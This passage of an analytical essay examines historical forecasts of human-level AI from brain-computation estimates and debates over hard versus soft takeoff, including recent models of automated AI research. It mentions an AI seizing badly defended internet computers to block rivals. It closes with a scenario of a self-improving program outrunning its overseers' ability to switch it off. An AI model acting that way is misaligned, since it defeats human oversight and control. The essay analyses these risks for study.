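where the logarithm is the number of doublings required. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is about 67 times as fast, or six doublings away. With a doubling every year, the machine arrives at about the start of 2004, and with one every 18 months, at about the start of 2007. Bostrom gave the range as 2004 to 2008.

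For his upper figure of 10¹⁷ he gave 2015 to 2024. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so it should move the date by ten years at the faster rate and fifteen at the slower one. His published years are a year further apart, presumably because he rounded. Fifteen years is also the time from 1997 to 2012, so two people who agreed about progress in computer hardware could still disagree about whether 2012 was early or late because they had different views of what a neuron does.

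The table repeats the calculation from the same starting point. It includes the figure of 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil settled on in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* after reviewing several estimates.

| Operations per second | Basis | Doublings after 1997 | Year, doubling every 12 months | Year, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec's retina | 6 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil's choice | 13 | 2010 | 2017 |
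| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's count of signals | 16 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Detailed simulation, as in Blue Brain | 24 | 2021 | 2033 |

All these years are for the world's best supercomputer, which is rarely free for AI research. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers had a machine of the required speed. Moravec expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade, but saw no reason to spend $20 million on an artificial human when real ones were plentiful and inexpensive. He thought such machines would make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000. The fall from $20 million to $1,000 is a factor of 20,000, or about fourteen more doublings, which takes another 14 to 21 years. He therefore expected suitable cheap machines in the 2020s, even though his brain estimate was the lowest in the table.

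To get a date before 2012, then, you need either a low estimate of the brain's computing power or Kurzweil's middling estimate with computing power doubling every year. You also need somebody to devote one of the world's best computers to the job, and the software to be ready when the hardware is.

### Bostrom's fifteen years for the software

Bostrom's paper comes closest to a reasoned case for 2012. He proposed developing the software by finding out how the brain learns and having a computer learn the same way, with cameras, microphones and human teachers. He thought neuroscientists might know enough about the principles in about fifteen years, "i.e. by year 2012", but called this "a wild guess".

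Bostrom did argue that little remained to be discovered. The cortex, the outer part of the brain that does most high-level thinking, seems to be quite flexible. In one experiment, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and it became sensitive to visual features. In another, people who had been blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom concluded that the cortex may learn most of what it does using a few general rules, perhaps only two or three, and that researchers were not far from knowing them. If evolution had instead wired each human ability separately, researchers would have to work out an enormous number of special circuits.

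This makes a short search more plausible, but it doesn't show that the search will take fifteen years. Bostrom also supported that figure by noting that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and had come a long way since. He doubted that backpropagation, then the usual way of training artificial neural networks, could cope with more than a few thousand neurons, but researchers later scaled it up enormously and now use it to train large AI systems.

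Combining the 2012 guess with Bostrom's earliest hardware dates suggests that a project with a top supercomputer might have had everything it needed by 2012. Adding his ten-year delay before researchers got such machines moves the date to between 2014 and 2018. Bostrom himself claimed much less, putting the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent. In a March 2008 postscript, he explained that he had deliberately written of outlining "the case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century, since one could also outline a case against it.

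Some people also chose 2012 for reasons unrelated to computers. Terence McKenna, an American writer on psychedelic drugs, believed that the universe was moving towards ever greater "novelty". He derived a curve of this novelty from the order of the 64 figures in the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, and matched it to historical events so that it ended on 21 December 2012, when a long cycle of the Maya calendar was also supposed to finish. His method was numerology and did not consider brain speed, the growth of computing or AI, so his date matches the year given by Novamente and Voss only by coincidence and does not support their predictions.

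### Why Kurzweil said 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power by 2010, which is the table's figure for 10¹⁶ and yearly doubling. He expected $1,000 to buy the same power by around 2020. Brain scanning would then lead to an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing with it could not tell it from a person. Kurzweil was about as optimistic about hardware as anyone who hoped for AI by 2012, but he allowed far more time for everything else, with nineteen years between the first adequate computer and the first human-level AI.

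Kurzweil's singularity comes sixteen years after that, in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, the computers made in a single year would perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, which was his estimate of the combined capacity of all living human brains. He did not consider this a singularity, because it would not expand our intelligence profoundly enough. He chose 2045 because by the mid-2040s $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's production would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

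This explains why he kept the two events so far apart. In his scheme, a machine as clever as a person adds one mind to the billions that already exist, and transforming everything takes a great many much faster machines. People who expected a hard takeoff thought the first such machine would matter far more, because it could improve itself. In a comment on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil saw no role for self-improving AI except to keep technology on the curve he had already drawn.

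AI Impacts found the threshold arbitrary. If a year's output of computers equals the whole of humanity in the early 2030s, that already seems disruptive enough, and it is unclear why the threshold should be a factor of a billion. The growth rate is also odd. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ for the same money takes thirty doublings, and Kurzweil fits them into about fifteen years, or one every six months, because he believed the pace of doubling would itself speed up. If computing power per dollar had doubled only once a year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, the thirty doublings would have taken until the early 2060s.

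Kurzweil has nevertheless stood by his date. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, The New Republic's review of his 2024 sequel, found him even more confident in the date than before.

### The hardware arrived

The forecasts of computing power turned out rather well. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Bostrom recorded that computers had now passed Moravec's estimate for the brain, within the period he had predicted. The next factor of ten took a little longer than people had hoped. In 2000 Bostrom had reported that IBM expected to have a machine of more than 10¹⁵ operations per second ready around 2005. The first computer to reach that speed on the standard test was another IBM machine, Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2008. Japan's K computer passed Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ in 2011, a year after his date, and the American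 machine Summit passed Bostrom's 10¹⁷ in 2018. (The standard test counts arithmetic operations, which are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, but the difference is small compared with the gaps between the brain estimates.)

Human-level AI did not arrive in 2005, 2008 or 2012. Bostrom wrote in postscripts of 2005 and 2008 that no major breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The outcome alone doesn't tell us why. Matching the brain may take more computing power than Moravec thought, or the machines may have been fast enough but nobody had the software. Also, as Moravec had predicted, nobody was using the machines for this purpose; Roadrunner, for example, was mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons.

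The absence of human-level AI in 2008 shows that anyone who expected it to follow almost automatically once the hardware existed was wrong. It does not refute Moravec, who had never predicted human-level AI for that year.

### Whether software keeps up

Moravec had some evidence that progress in software does follow progress in hardware. Between 1960 and 1990, he argued, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful for the money, but AI researchers hardly benefited, because their budgets shrank and they moved to cheaper machines. A typical AI program ran at about a million instructions per second throughout. On his account, AI stalled because it had only the computing power of an insect. After 1990 the figure doubled yearly, reaching 500 million by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances.

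If his estimate for the brain is roughly right, those early programs had about a hundred-millionth of the computing power they needed, and even a brilliant programmer could not have produced a human-level AI in 1980. Bostrom used the same point to argue that the failures of the 1970s and 1980s were no guide to the future. This is a sensible use of a hardware trend, because it identifies a condition that AI may have to meet and gives a reason to doubt any predicted date that comes before hardware could meet it.

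Even that much is uncertain, because a program need not work like a brain. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's own adviser, thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Even if Moravec was right that faster computers were necessary, his record of the 1990s doesn't show that they were enough. Researchers in vision and speech already had methods that more computing power could improve, whereas nobody had a weak but working general intelligence that only needed a faster machine.

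Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", in a passage of his book quoted by AI Impacts, but he argued that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially too. The resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year, and he thought researchers quickly turned such data into working models. In a talk of July 2006, according to the notes in Chao and Aggarwal (2006), *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he added that the human genome comes to only 30 to 100 million bytes when compressed. He concluded that the brain's design must be vastly simpler than the finished brain, and simple enough for people to manage. He also mentioned a simulation of more than 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement.

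The neuroscientist David Linden replied that Kurzweil was confusing data with insight. The data may well grow exponentially, but Linden thought understanding grew only linearly, as it had in genetics, where sequencing rapidly became cheaper while knowledge of what the genes do lagged far behind. Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, made a similar objection to the 2045 date. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* judged that Allen had not given enough support to settle the matter, which would take better measures of progress in brain science and AI. Kurzweil's argument has the same gap, because even if scan resolution doubles every year, you can't derive a date of 2029 without knowing how sharp the scans must be and how long they take to interpret.

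Kurzweil sometimes measured software directly. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he compared the speech recognition software that $50 bought at the time with a $5,000 package from 1985, which knew 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and couldn't follow continuous speech. The improvement is real, but it covers a single task and doesn't show how many other abilities a general AI would need or how hard they would be to develop.

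### McDermott and Goertzel

The computer scientist Drew McDermott joined the dispute in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), and Goertzel answered him there in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). According to a summary by Proulx (2007), McDermott argued that Kurzweil had not proved that a singularity was coming, that scanning a brain into a computer would not by itself explain human intelligence, and that machines could not realistically keep improving themselves without limit.

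McDermott's complaint about scanning matters most for the dates. If researchers copied a brain perfectly and the copy worked, they would have a human-level AI without understanding it. They would need that understanding to design something better, or to save computing power by leaving out detail, because they can't tell which details are safe to drop until they know what the parts do. Anyone who uses Moravec's 10¹⁴ is relying on that knowledge. Without it, a forecaster has to assume a more detailed copy and a faster computer, which makes the hardware date later.

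Goertzel thought McDermott's arguments against a singularity failed, and that Kurzweil had described one plausible future very well. But he thought Kurzweil was too confident, as people generally are, and wanted him to give ranges with his dates. He also suggested creating talking parrots in the online virtual world *Second Life* that would learn language from thousands of human players. He thought these or similar characters might become generally intelligent before anyone had emulated a whole brain.

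His own company was trying to build something close to this, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If AI doesn't have to imitate the brain, it doesn't have to wait for Kurzweil's schedule for brain scanning, and it could come well before 2029. The same reasoning also removes the support for 2029, because no chart can be used to predict when an AI that doesn't imitate the brain will learn to hold a conversation.

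### Aaronson and the fog

Aaronson had read *The Singularity Is Near* and liked Kurzweil's values more than his forecasts. He agreed that Kurzweil's future was compatible with the laws of physics, and acknowledged that Kurzweil knew exponential growth must end somewhere. His main objection came from his experience in mathematics and computer science, where people can often state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it. He had learned to look for easier questions that somebody would have to answer first, and for human-level AI many of these were still open. He compared the situation to climbing in fog, when even the best climbers can't usefully estimate the distance to the top.

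He also argued that AI could be making exciting progress and still have a very long way to go. He rejected the tendency of both enthusiasts and critics to present the field as either failing or bound to reach its ultimate goal within our lifetimes. If forced to guess, he would have said the goal was many more centuries or millennia away, though he allowed for surprises.

In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky agreed that the timing was very hard to predict. He had once dated the singularity from hardware trends himself, but he now wrote that Moore's law "isn't going to work for doodlysquat on AI", because the timing depended on fundamental research breakthroughs. He thought the same uncertainty counted against Aaronson's estimate of centuries. He argued that a problem feels hard when you don't know how to solve it, and that it is easy to mistake that feeling for knowledge that the solution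 is far away. Flight and atomic energy, he said, had looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were a century away and when they were five years away.

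## The theoretical argument for a hard takeoff

The argument for a hard takeoff begins with the first human-level machine, the point where the hardware charts end. It combines Good's intelligence explosion with the claim that each round of improvement should take less time than the one before.

### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky put this argument into numbers as a teenager. In *Sites*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity", which he was still revising more than four years later (*Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, 2001). He opens the essay by supposing that computing speeds double every two years and asking what will happen when "computer-based AIs are doing the research".

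Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, a blog post, quoted his answer. Chips don't improve by themselves, so speed really doubles every two years *of work*. If the workers are AIs running on those chips, the two years are "subjective" ones, meaning years as the workers experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one. The third doubling takes six months and the fourth takes three, and the whole series adds up to

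2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold increase) would take twenty years at the old rate, but in this series they take about a day and a half less than four years. All later doublings happen within that remaining day and a half. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published much the same argument in 1985.

The passage reminded Papworth of a joke that Elvis impersonators were multiplying so fast that they would make up a third of humanity by 2019. This would be a fair criticism of somebody who extended a curve without asking what drives it, but Yudkowsky did give a cause, that the product of the research also does the research. A better criticism would address whether that cause would work as he described.

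Each doubling might not take half as long as the one before, because designing a chip is only part of making one. Suppose that one year of each two-year cycle is design work and the other is factory work, which takes a year however fast the designers think. The first doubling still takes two years. The second takes half a year of design and a year in the factory, and later doublings get closer to one year without falling below it.

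| Doubling | Length, all design work | Total so far | Length, with a year in the factory | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 4.75 |
| 4th | 0.25 | 3.75 | 1.125 | 5.9 |
| 10th | 0.004 | 3.996 | 1.002 | 12 |

With the factory year included, speed eventually doubles once a year, indefinitely. A thousandfold increase then takes twelve years instead of twenty, which is still a soft takeoff by any of the usual definitions.

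A fixed delay of any length rules out infinite speed on a definite date, but only a long delay rules out a hard takeoff. If the part of each doubling that nobody can speed up lasts a month, the rate approaches one doubling a month, or about a four-thousandfold increase a year, which most people would call a hard takeoff.

Yudkowsky also assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that researchers in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have had to put in substantially more labour to keep progress going at the same rate. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, AIs that thought twice as fast after each doubling would still need two years for every step, even with no factories involved.

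### The growth equation

A single equation covers every case here except the factory:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*k*

This is Sandberg's model of knowledge growth, with knowledge replaced by capability, *I*. The strength of the feedback is again *k*. In the table, *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.3466 a year, so growth begins at a rate of one doubling every two years for any *k*.

| *k* | First doubling | Second | Third | In the long run |
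|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 years | 3.4 | 4.8 | Each takes 41 per cent longer than the last |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | Infinite after about 29 years |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Infinite after about 2.9 years |

Yudkowsky's series is the case *k* = 2. (It lasts four years instead of 2.9 because his AIs wait until the end of each step for their faster chips, whereas in the equation they benefit from every small gain at once.)

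The curves for the 1.1 and 2 rows both reach infinity on a definite date, but a thousandfold increase takes over fourteen years with *k* at 1.1 and less than three with *k* at 2. An argument for a hard takeoff therefore has to show either that *k* is well above 1, or that *k* is above 1 and growth starts at a much faster pace than a doubling every two years.

Two opposing effects determine *k*. A more capable AI does research faster, which raises *k*, but the easiest improvements tend to come first, and the growing difficulty of the rest lowers it. In the 2000s nobody had measured the balance between these effects, and it was not obvious what to measure. The ratings of chess programs, for example, rose in roughly a straight line for thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially, so using ratings for *I* would give a different *k* from using computing speed. The natural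 measure for this argument is the amount of useful research an AI can do, because the feedback depends on it.

Engineers have always used existing computers to design new ones. In a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the chip maker Intel had to use computers from 1998, or could use some from 2018. He admitted that he didn't know, but he thought it would be badly wrong to expect progress to drop to its 1998 level in the first case, and he was equally unwilling to believe in a tenfold speed-up in the second. His reason was that human engineers did most of the thinking, and a new computer did not make them think any faster. If he was right, the weak feedback seen in the past neither refutes nor supports his series, which is about engineers who run on the chips, so the crucial number had to come from theory.

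### A program that rewrites itself

A seed AI can start using new code almost as soon as it has written it, whereas a new chip design is useless until somebody builds the chip. The programmers begin with a system that has modest programming skill. It finds an improvement to its own code, perhaps a quicker way of searching through possible solutions, and the improved version looks for the next one. At first people do nearly all the work. Later the program contributes more than they do, and from then on its progress depends mainly on its own ability.

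Even Yudkowsky did not expect the whole process to be quick. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes his reply when someone suggested that he was predicting growth by a factor of 10²⁰ in a week. He thought that sounded wrong, except perhaps for the very end. He expected "some number of years" of work to bring the AI to a critical point, where the hard takeoff would begin. The AI would then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology, and more after that.

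The self-improvement loop could also stall. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run, and a good one can translate its own source code into a faster version of itself. Repeating the process with the faster compiler produces the same compiler, only sooner, because it has become faster without getting better at finding improvements. A seed AI would have to keep getting better at finding improvements, and by enough each time to make up for the greater difficulty of those that remained. A program might do this, but the ability to edit its own code doesn't guarantee it.

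### UberTool

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that self-improvement would let one small project get far ahead of everyone else. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on their shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate they held in 2011.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving other tools. It plans to keep its best inventions to itself and use them to make better ones, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success, and argued that a small team building a seed AI has much the same business plan.

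Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would rapidly improve each other. He assembled a skilled team, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team was breaking up. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have saved the project, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

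Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He called the missing factor "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor can use its output to produce more. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and didn't see why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

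Yudkowsky has the better argument about Engelbart. A mouse saves a programmer some time but doesn't supply ideas, so Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about tools that do. Hanson's argument about thousands of small insights is harder to dismiss. If progress in AI consists of many minor discoveries, a program that has just reached the level of one good researcher adds only one researcher to the many the world already has. It would become a serious competitor only once it had enough hardware to run thousands of copies, which would together form a large community of tool builders.

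### Chimpanzees and the value of knowledge

Yudkowsky argued partly from biology that small changes could have large effects. Humans and chimpanzees are closely related and have broadly similar brains, but only humans have science. He attributed the difference to a small improvement in brain architecture and inferred that a small improvement in an AI's design might matter just as much. He added that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, and that the brain "just doesn't look all that complicated" compared with a computer operating system. Kurzweil had made a similar argument from the size of the genome, but Yudkowsky used it to support the idea that a small team could make a sudden jump.

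Hanson thought content, meaning the knowledge a mind contains, mattered more than this implies. He argued that a new AI with an excellent design would still have to learn an enormous amount, and that other people would hold most of the knowledge it needed. Yudkowsky answered in the 2011 rematch that chimpanzees, whose brains are similar to human brains, don't outperform people in any branch of science by having "more relevant content".

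This reply shows that knowledge can't make up for a brain that is unable to use it, but not that a brain can do without knowledge. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing or laboratories. Each generation had to add to what earlier ones knew, and the gap between chimpanzees and modern science includes all of that accumulated knowledge. An AI could acquire much of it by reading, which would give it an advantage over a Stone Age human. But it would then start with the same recorded knowledge as everybody else, and would have to make new discoveries through its own thinking and experiments.

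The genome argument has a similar gap, because a short program can require a lot of computing power. Garfinkel accepts that something like 10 million lines of code might be enough, in principle, to train a system with a person's abilities, but he points out that the main obstacle could still be computing power rather than insight.

Garfinkel thinks the evidence since 2008 favours Hanson on this question, because huge amounts of computing and data have been central to progress in AI. But Hanson had also praised Lenat's Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense facts, which Garfinkel now regards as a clear dead end. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky was more reasonable on some other points.

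### One winner or many

A takeoff could be very fast without being local. Hanson thought that a new technology might greatly accelerate growth, but expected that growth to spread across the world economy. He listed more than a dozen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. A winner gains more when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when one victory makes the next easier. It gains less when it needs supplies from other firms, or when other firms can find out what it is doing and copy it.

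He used the list to explain the past. The ancestors of present-day life apparently wiped out all other life on Earth. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly because information had become much "leakier", so people could learn to plant wheat by watching a neighbour.

Yudkowsky agreed with the factors but not with Hanson's choice of precedents. He thought farming set too low a standard, and asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two occasions when something really had taken over the world (presumably the origin of life and the appearance of human brains). He also thought AI projects with different values would have less reason to share their work than Engelbart had to share the mouse, and that an AI that seized all the badly defended computers on the internet could keep its rivals from using them.

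Precedents can't settle this, since there are only a handful and each man could choose the ones that suited him. But we can at least compare how fast advances leak with how fast they are made. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly released models lag the best closed ones by four months. That is a modest lead at the present pace. If one company's progress became ten times faster and its rivals still took four months to match each advance, its lead would equal more than three years of work at today's pace. Leaks would keep the takeoff shared only if they sped up too, or if the rivals were automating their own research at about the same time.

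### Hardware overhang and the trouble with an early hard takeoff

A program can have a sudden effect without improving its own design. If a human-level AI needs one computer and its owner has a thousand, the owner can run a thousand copies the same day, or perhaps fewer copies at higher speed. This spare capacity is called a hardware overhang. It fits the idea of a hard takeoff well because nobody has to build anything to go from one AI to a thousand.

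The argument for a hard takeoff fits less well with dates such as 2012. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises a talk that Sandberg and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute had just given. They started from a common argument with three steps. Cheap computers will match the brain by some date, such as 2040, human-level AI will follow within thirty years, and an intelligence explosion will follow the AI. They found the first step pretty plausible and the last moderately so. Critics usually attacked the second, because people could have a fast enough computer and still not know how to program it.

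Sandberg and Shulman thought those critics had a point. Computing power had increased a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machines had not become nearly that much more intelligent. They suspected that AI depended on rare discoveries that had to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for a year probably can't do what a thousand can do in ten years, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

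They then asked how much hardware would be available when the first human-level AI appeared. If the software is easy to write, somebody will write it as soon as computers are just powerful enough to run it. The first AI will then need one of the largest machines researchers can afford, leaving little hardware for copies, and the intelligence explosion will at first go no faster than Moore's law. If the software is hard to write, computers will keep improving for years before the AI arrives, and there will be a large hardware overhang by then. A takeoff should therefore be soft if it comes early and sharp if it comes late. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

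Kurzweil's forecast is easy to criticize because it leaves nineteen years between the first supercomputer powerful enough to run a human-level AI and the first such AI. If computing power doubled every year over that period, the top machine of 2029 could run about 500,000 of these AIs, yet he expected the singularity to take another sixteen years.

The argument also poses a problem for people who expected both an early AI and a hard takeoff, but how serious it is depends on how much computing power a mind needs. The K computer performed 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2011, and Summit performed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Dividing these speeds by the brain estimates in the previous section gives the number of human-speed minds each could have run.

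| Computing power of one mind | Minds on the top computer, 2011 | Minds on the top computer, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 1 | 10 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom) | A tenth | 1 |

An AI built in 2012 could have run a hundred copies of itself if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, but hardly any if Kurzweil's or Bostrom's was. So an early AI can have an overhang, meaning more computing power available than it needs, provided that a mind requires very little.

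But this defense implies that the hardware had been good enough since about 2005 and that only the software was missing. In that case, we can't predict from hardware trends when the software will arrive, and if Sandberg and Shulman were right about rare discoveries, it could arrive as easily in 2040 as in 2012.

An early AI would not guarantee a soft takeoff, though. The argument that it would assumes that, once the first AI exists, only new hardware can increase the number of copies. But a seed AI that made its own code ten times as efficient could run ten copies on the hardware that had run one, which would have the same effect as an overhang. The argument also assumes that running an AI takes all the computing power used to create it. A system that learns may need a huge amount of computing to train but very little to run afterwards, and it could be copied in minutes. Chan and colleagues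 calculate that once AI systems match expert AI researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Even if its makers could barely afford to train it, such an AI could still have an enormous overhang.

A late but smooth takeoff is also coherent. If AI arrives in pieces, and each partial success is put to use as soon as it is ready, hardware does not go unused until one final discovery. Sandberg's dilemma applies most strongly to people who expect a single program to go from useless to human-level in one step.

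### How confident anyone should have been

Yudkowsky expected a small team to combine its own deep insights with published ones and build an AI able to reprogram itself. In the 2011 rematch, he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for this scenario. Garfinkel objects that this would have been an extraordinary event, and that the arguments from chimpanzees, the genome and the supposed simplicity of the brain were weak grounds for expecting it. He also thinks the scenario was strongly influenced by the AI of the time, when people improved programs mainly by writing better code rather than by training them on data.

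A later clarification of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* narrowed its claim to say that it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to give a fast takeoff a *very high* probability, because the arguments had significant gaps and their supporters had not yet dealt with many possible reasons for a slow one. Some people became more sympathetic to a slow takeoff when they later read those reasons. The clarification did not claim that researchers now agree on a slow takeoff.

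This seems right even without hindsight. In 2005 anyone could have changed one premise of the doubling series, as with the factory year, and seen that it no longer led to an explosion. But nobody had grounds to be very confident in a soft takeoff either, since nobody knew whether *k* was above or below 1.

### Estimates of the feedback since 2025

Researchers have since tried to measure the feedback. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough note, distinguishes three loops in which AI could improve software, chip technology or chip production. Only the software loop doesn't require manufacturing new chips, so most of the research has focused on it.

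Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that this loop could overcome diminishing returns. The central quantity in this literature is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AIs do all the research, doubling their efficiency also doubles the workforce. In the simplest version of the model, where extra researchers don't get in each other's way, *k* = 2 − 1/*r*, and the earlier cases fall into place:

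| *r* | *k* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times |
| 1.9 | 1.47 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times |
| No diminishing returns | 2 | The same | 0.5 times |

The last row is Yudkowsky's series. The rows for 1.2 and 1.9 use the lowest and highest central estimates of *r* that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained in 2025 from past progress in three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed AI research, then within about a year and a half progress would be ten times faster than it is today.

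This depends on *r* staying in that range, which is a large assumption. In the simple model, at *r* = 1.9, progress becomes ten times faster after seven doublings, when software is about 130 times as efficient as at the start. At *r* = 1.2, the same speedup takes twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement in efficiency, and software might reach its limits first. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore includes the distance to those limits in its model. It also relies heavily on the same 2024 estimates of research returns as Eth and Davidson, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

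Estimates of *r* are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses growth rates of 0.92 a year for efficiency at a fixed task and 0.86 for research labour. Dividing the first by the second gives a rough *r* of 1.07, but the ends of the paper's ranges give values from under 0.4 to over 3.

Training runs impose a delay similar to the factory year, but shorter. They can now take three months or more, and faster researchers don't automatically shorten them. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that each generation might take less time to train than the last, because better algorithms have made both training and experiments more efficient in the past. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, but nobody knows how much either method would help.

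Computing power for experiments is the more serious objection. Suppose AI researchers multiply but the computers on which they test their ideas do not. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with a standard formula from economics. With equal weight on computing *K* and labour *L*, research output is

*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

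The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, extra researchers are useless without extra computers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.61 as its main value and 0.83 as its upper limit. If *K* stays fixed while *L* grows without limit, the formula caps output at about three times its original level when σ is 0.61 and about thirty times when σ is 0.83. Above 1, there is no ceiling. These figures leave out any improvement in how much the AIs can learn from each experiment, which would raise the ceiling.

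Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ range from no substitution to easy substitution. A software-only explosion might be possible if researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in a very large model. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that it can't happen. The companies that run these experiments hold most of the records that could help settle the question, and outsiders have seen few of them.

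## How a hard takeoff would differ from a gradual one

In the 2000s nobody could measure how much a self-improving AI would speed itself up, so people often discussed takeoff by describing scenarios. They assumed a premise, such as "superintelligence follows within weeks", and worked out what would happen next. A scenario can't show that its premise is true, and vivid details may make it seem more likely than it is, even though each added detail is another thing that could turn out wrong. But a scenario can show what people would gain or lose if the premise held, and whether a plan that suits one kind of takeoff would fail in the other.

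### One program, two timelines

Suppose that in January 2012 a company with thirty employees finishes a program that can do the intellectual work of a competent adult. The program has to run on one of the ten fastest computers in the world, which the company rents for $10 million a year. Two timelines could follow, depending on how much each improvement to the program helps it find the next one.

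In the first timeline, each improvement helps a great deal. During its second week the program rewrites the part of its code that learns, and by the end of January its programmers can no longer follow the changes. By mid-February it is better than the best people in every field. The thirty employees know something extraordinary is happening, and an engineer at the computing centre may wonder why the machine is so busy, but rival firms and governments know nothing unless somebody tells them. The official employment figures for January look normal, because no other firm has had time to buy the program. For about five weeks the employees can switch the machine off, keep it off the internet or ask for help, but that is too little time for any parliament to draft and pass a considered law. After that, jobs and wages depend almost entirely on what the superintelligence does, and on who controls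 it, if anyone does.

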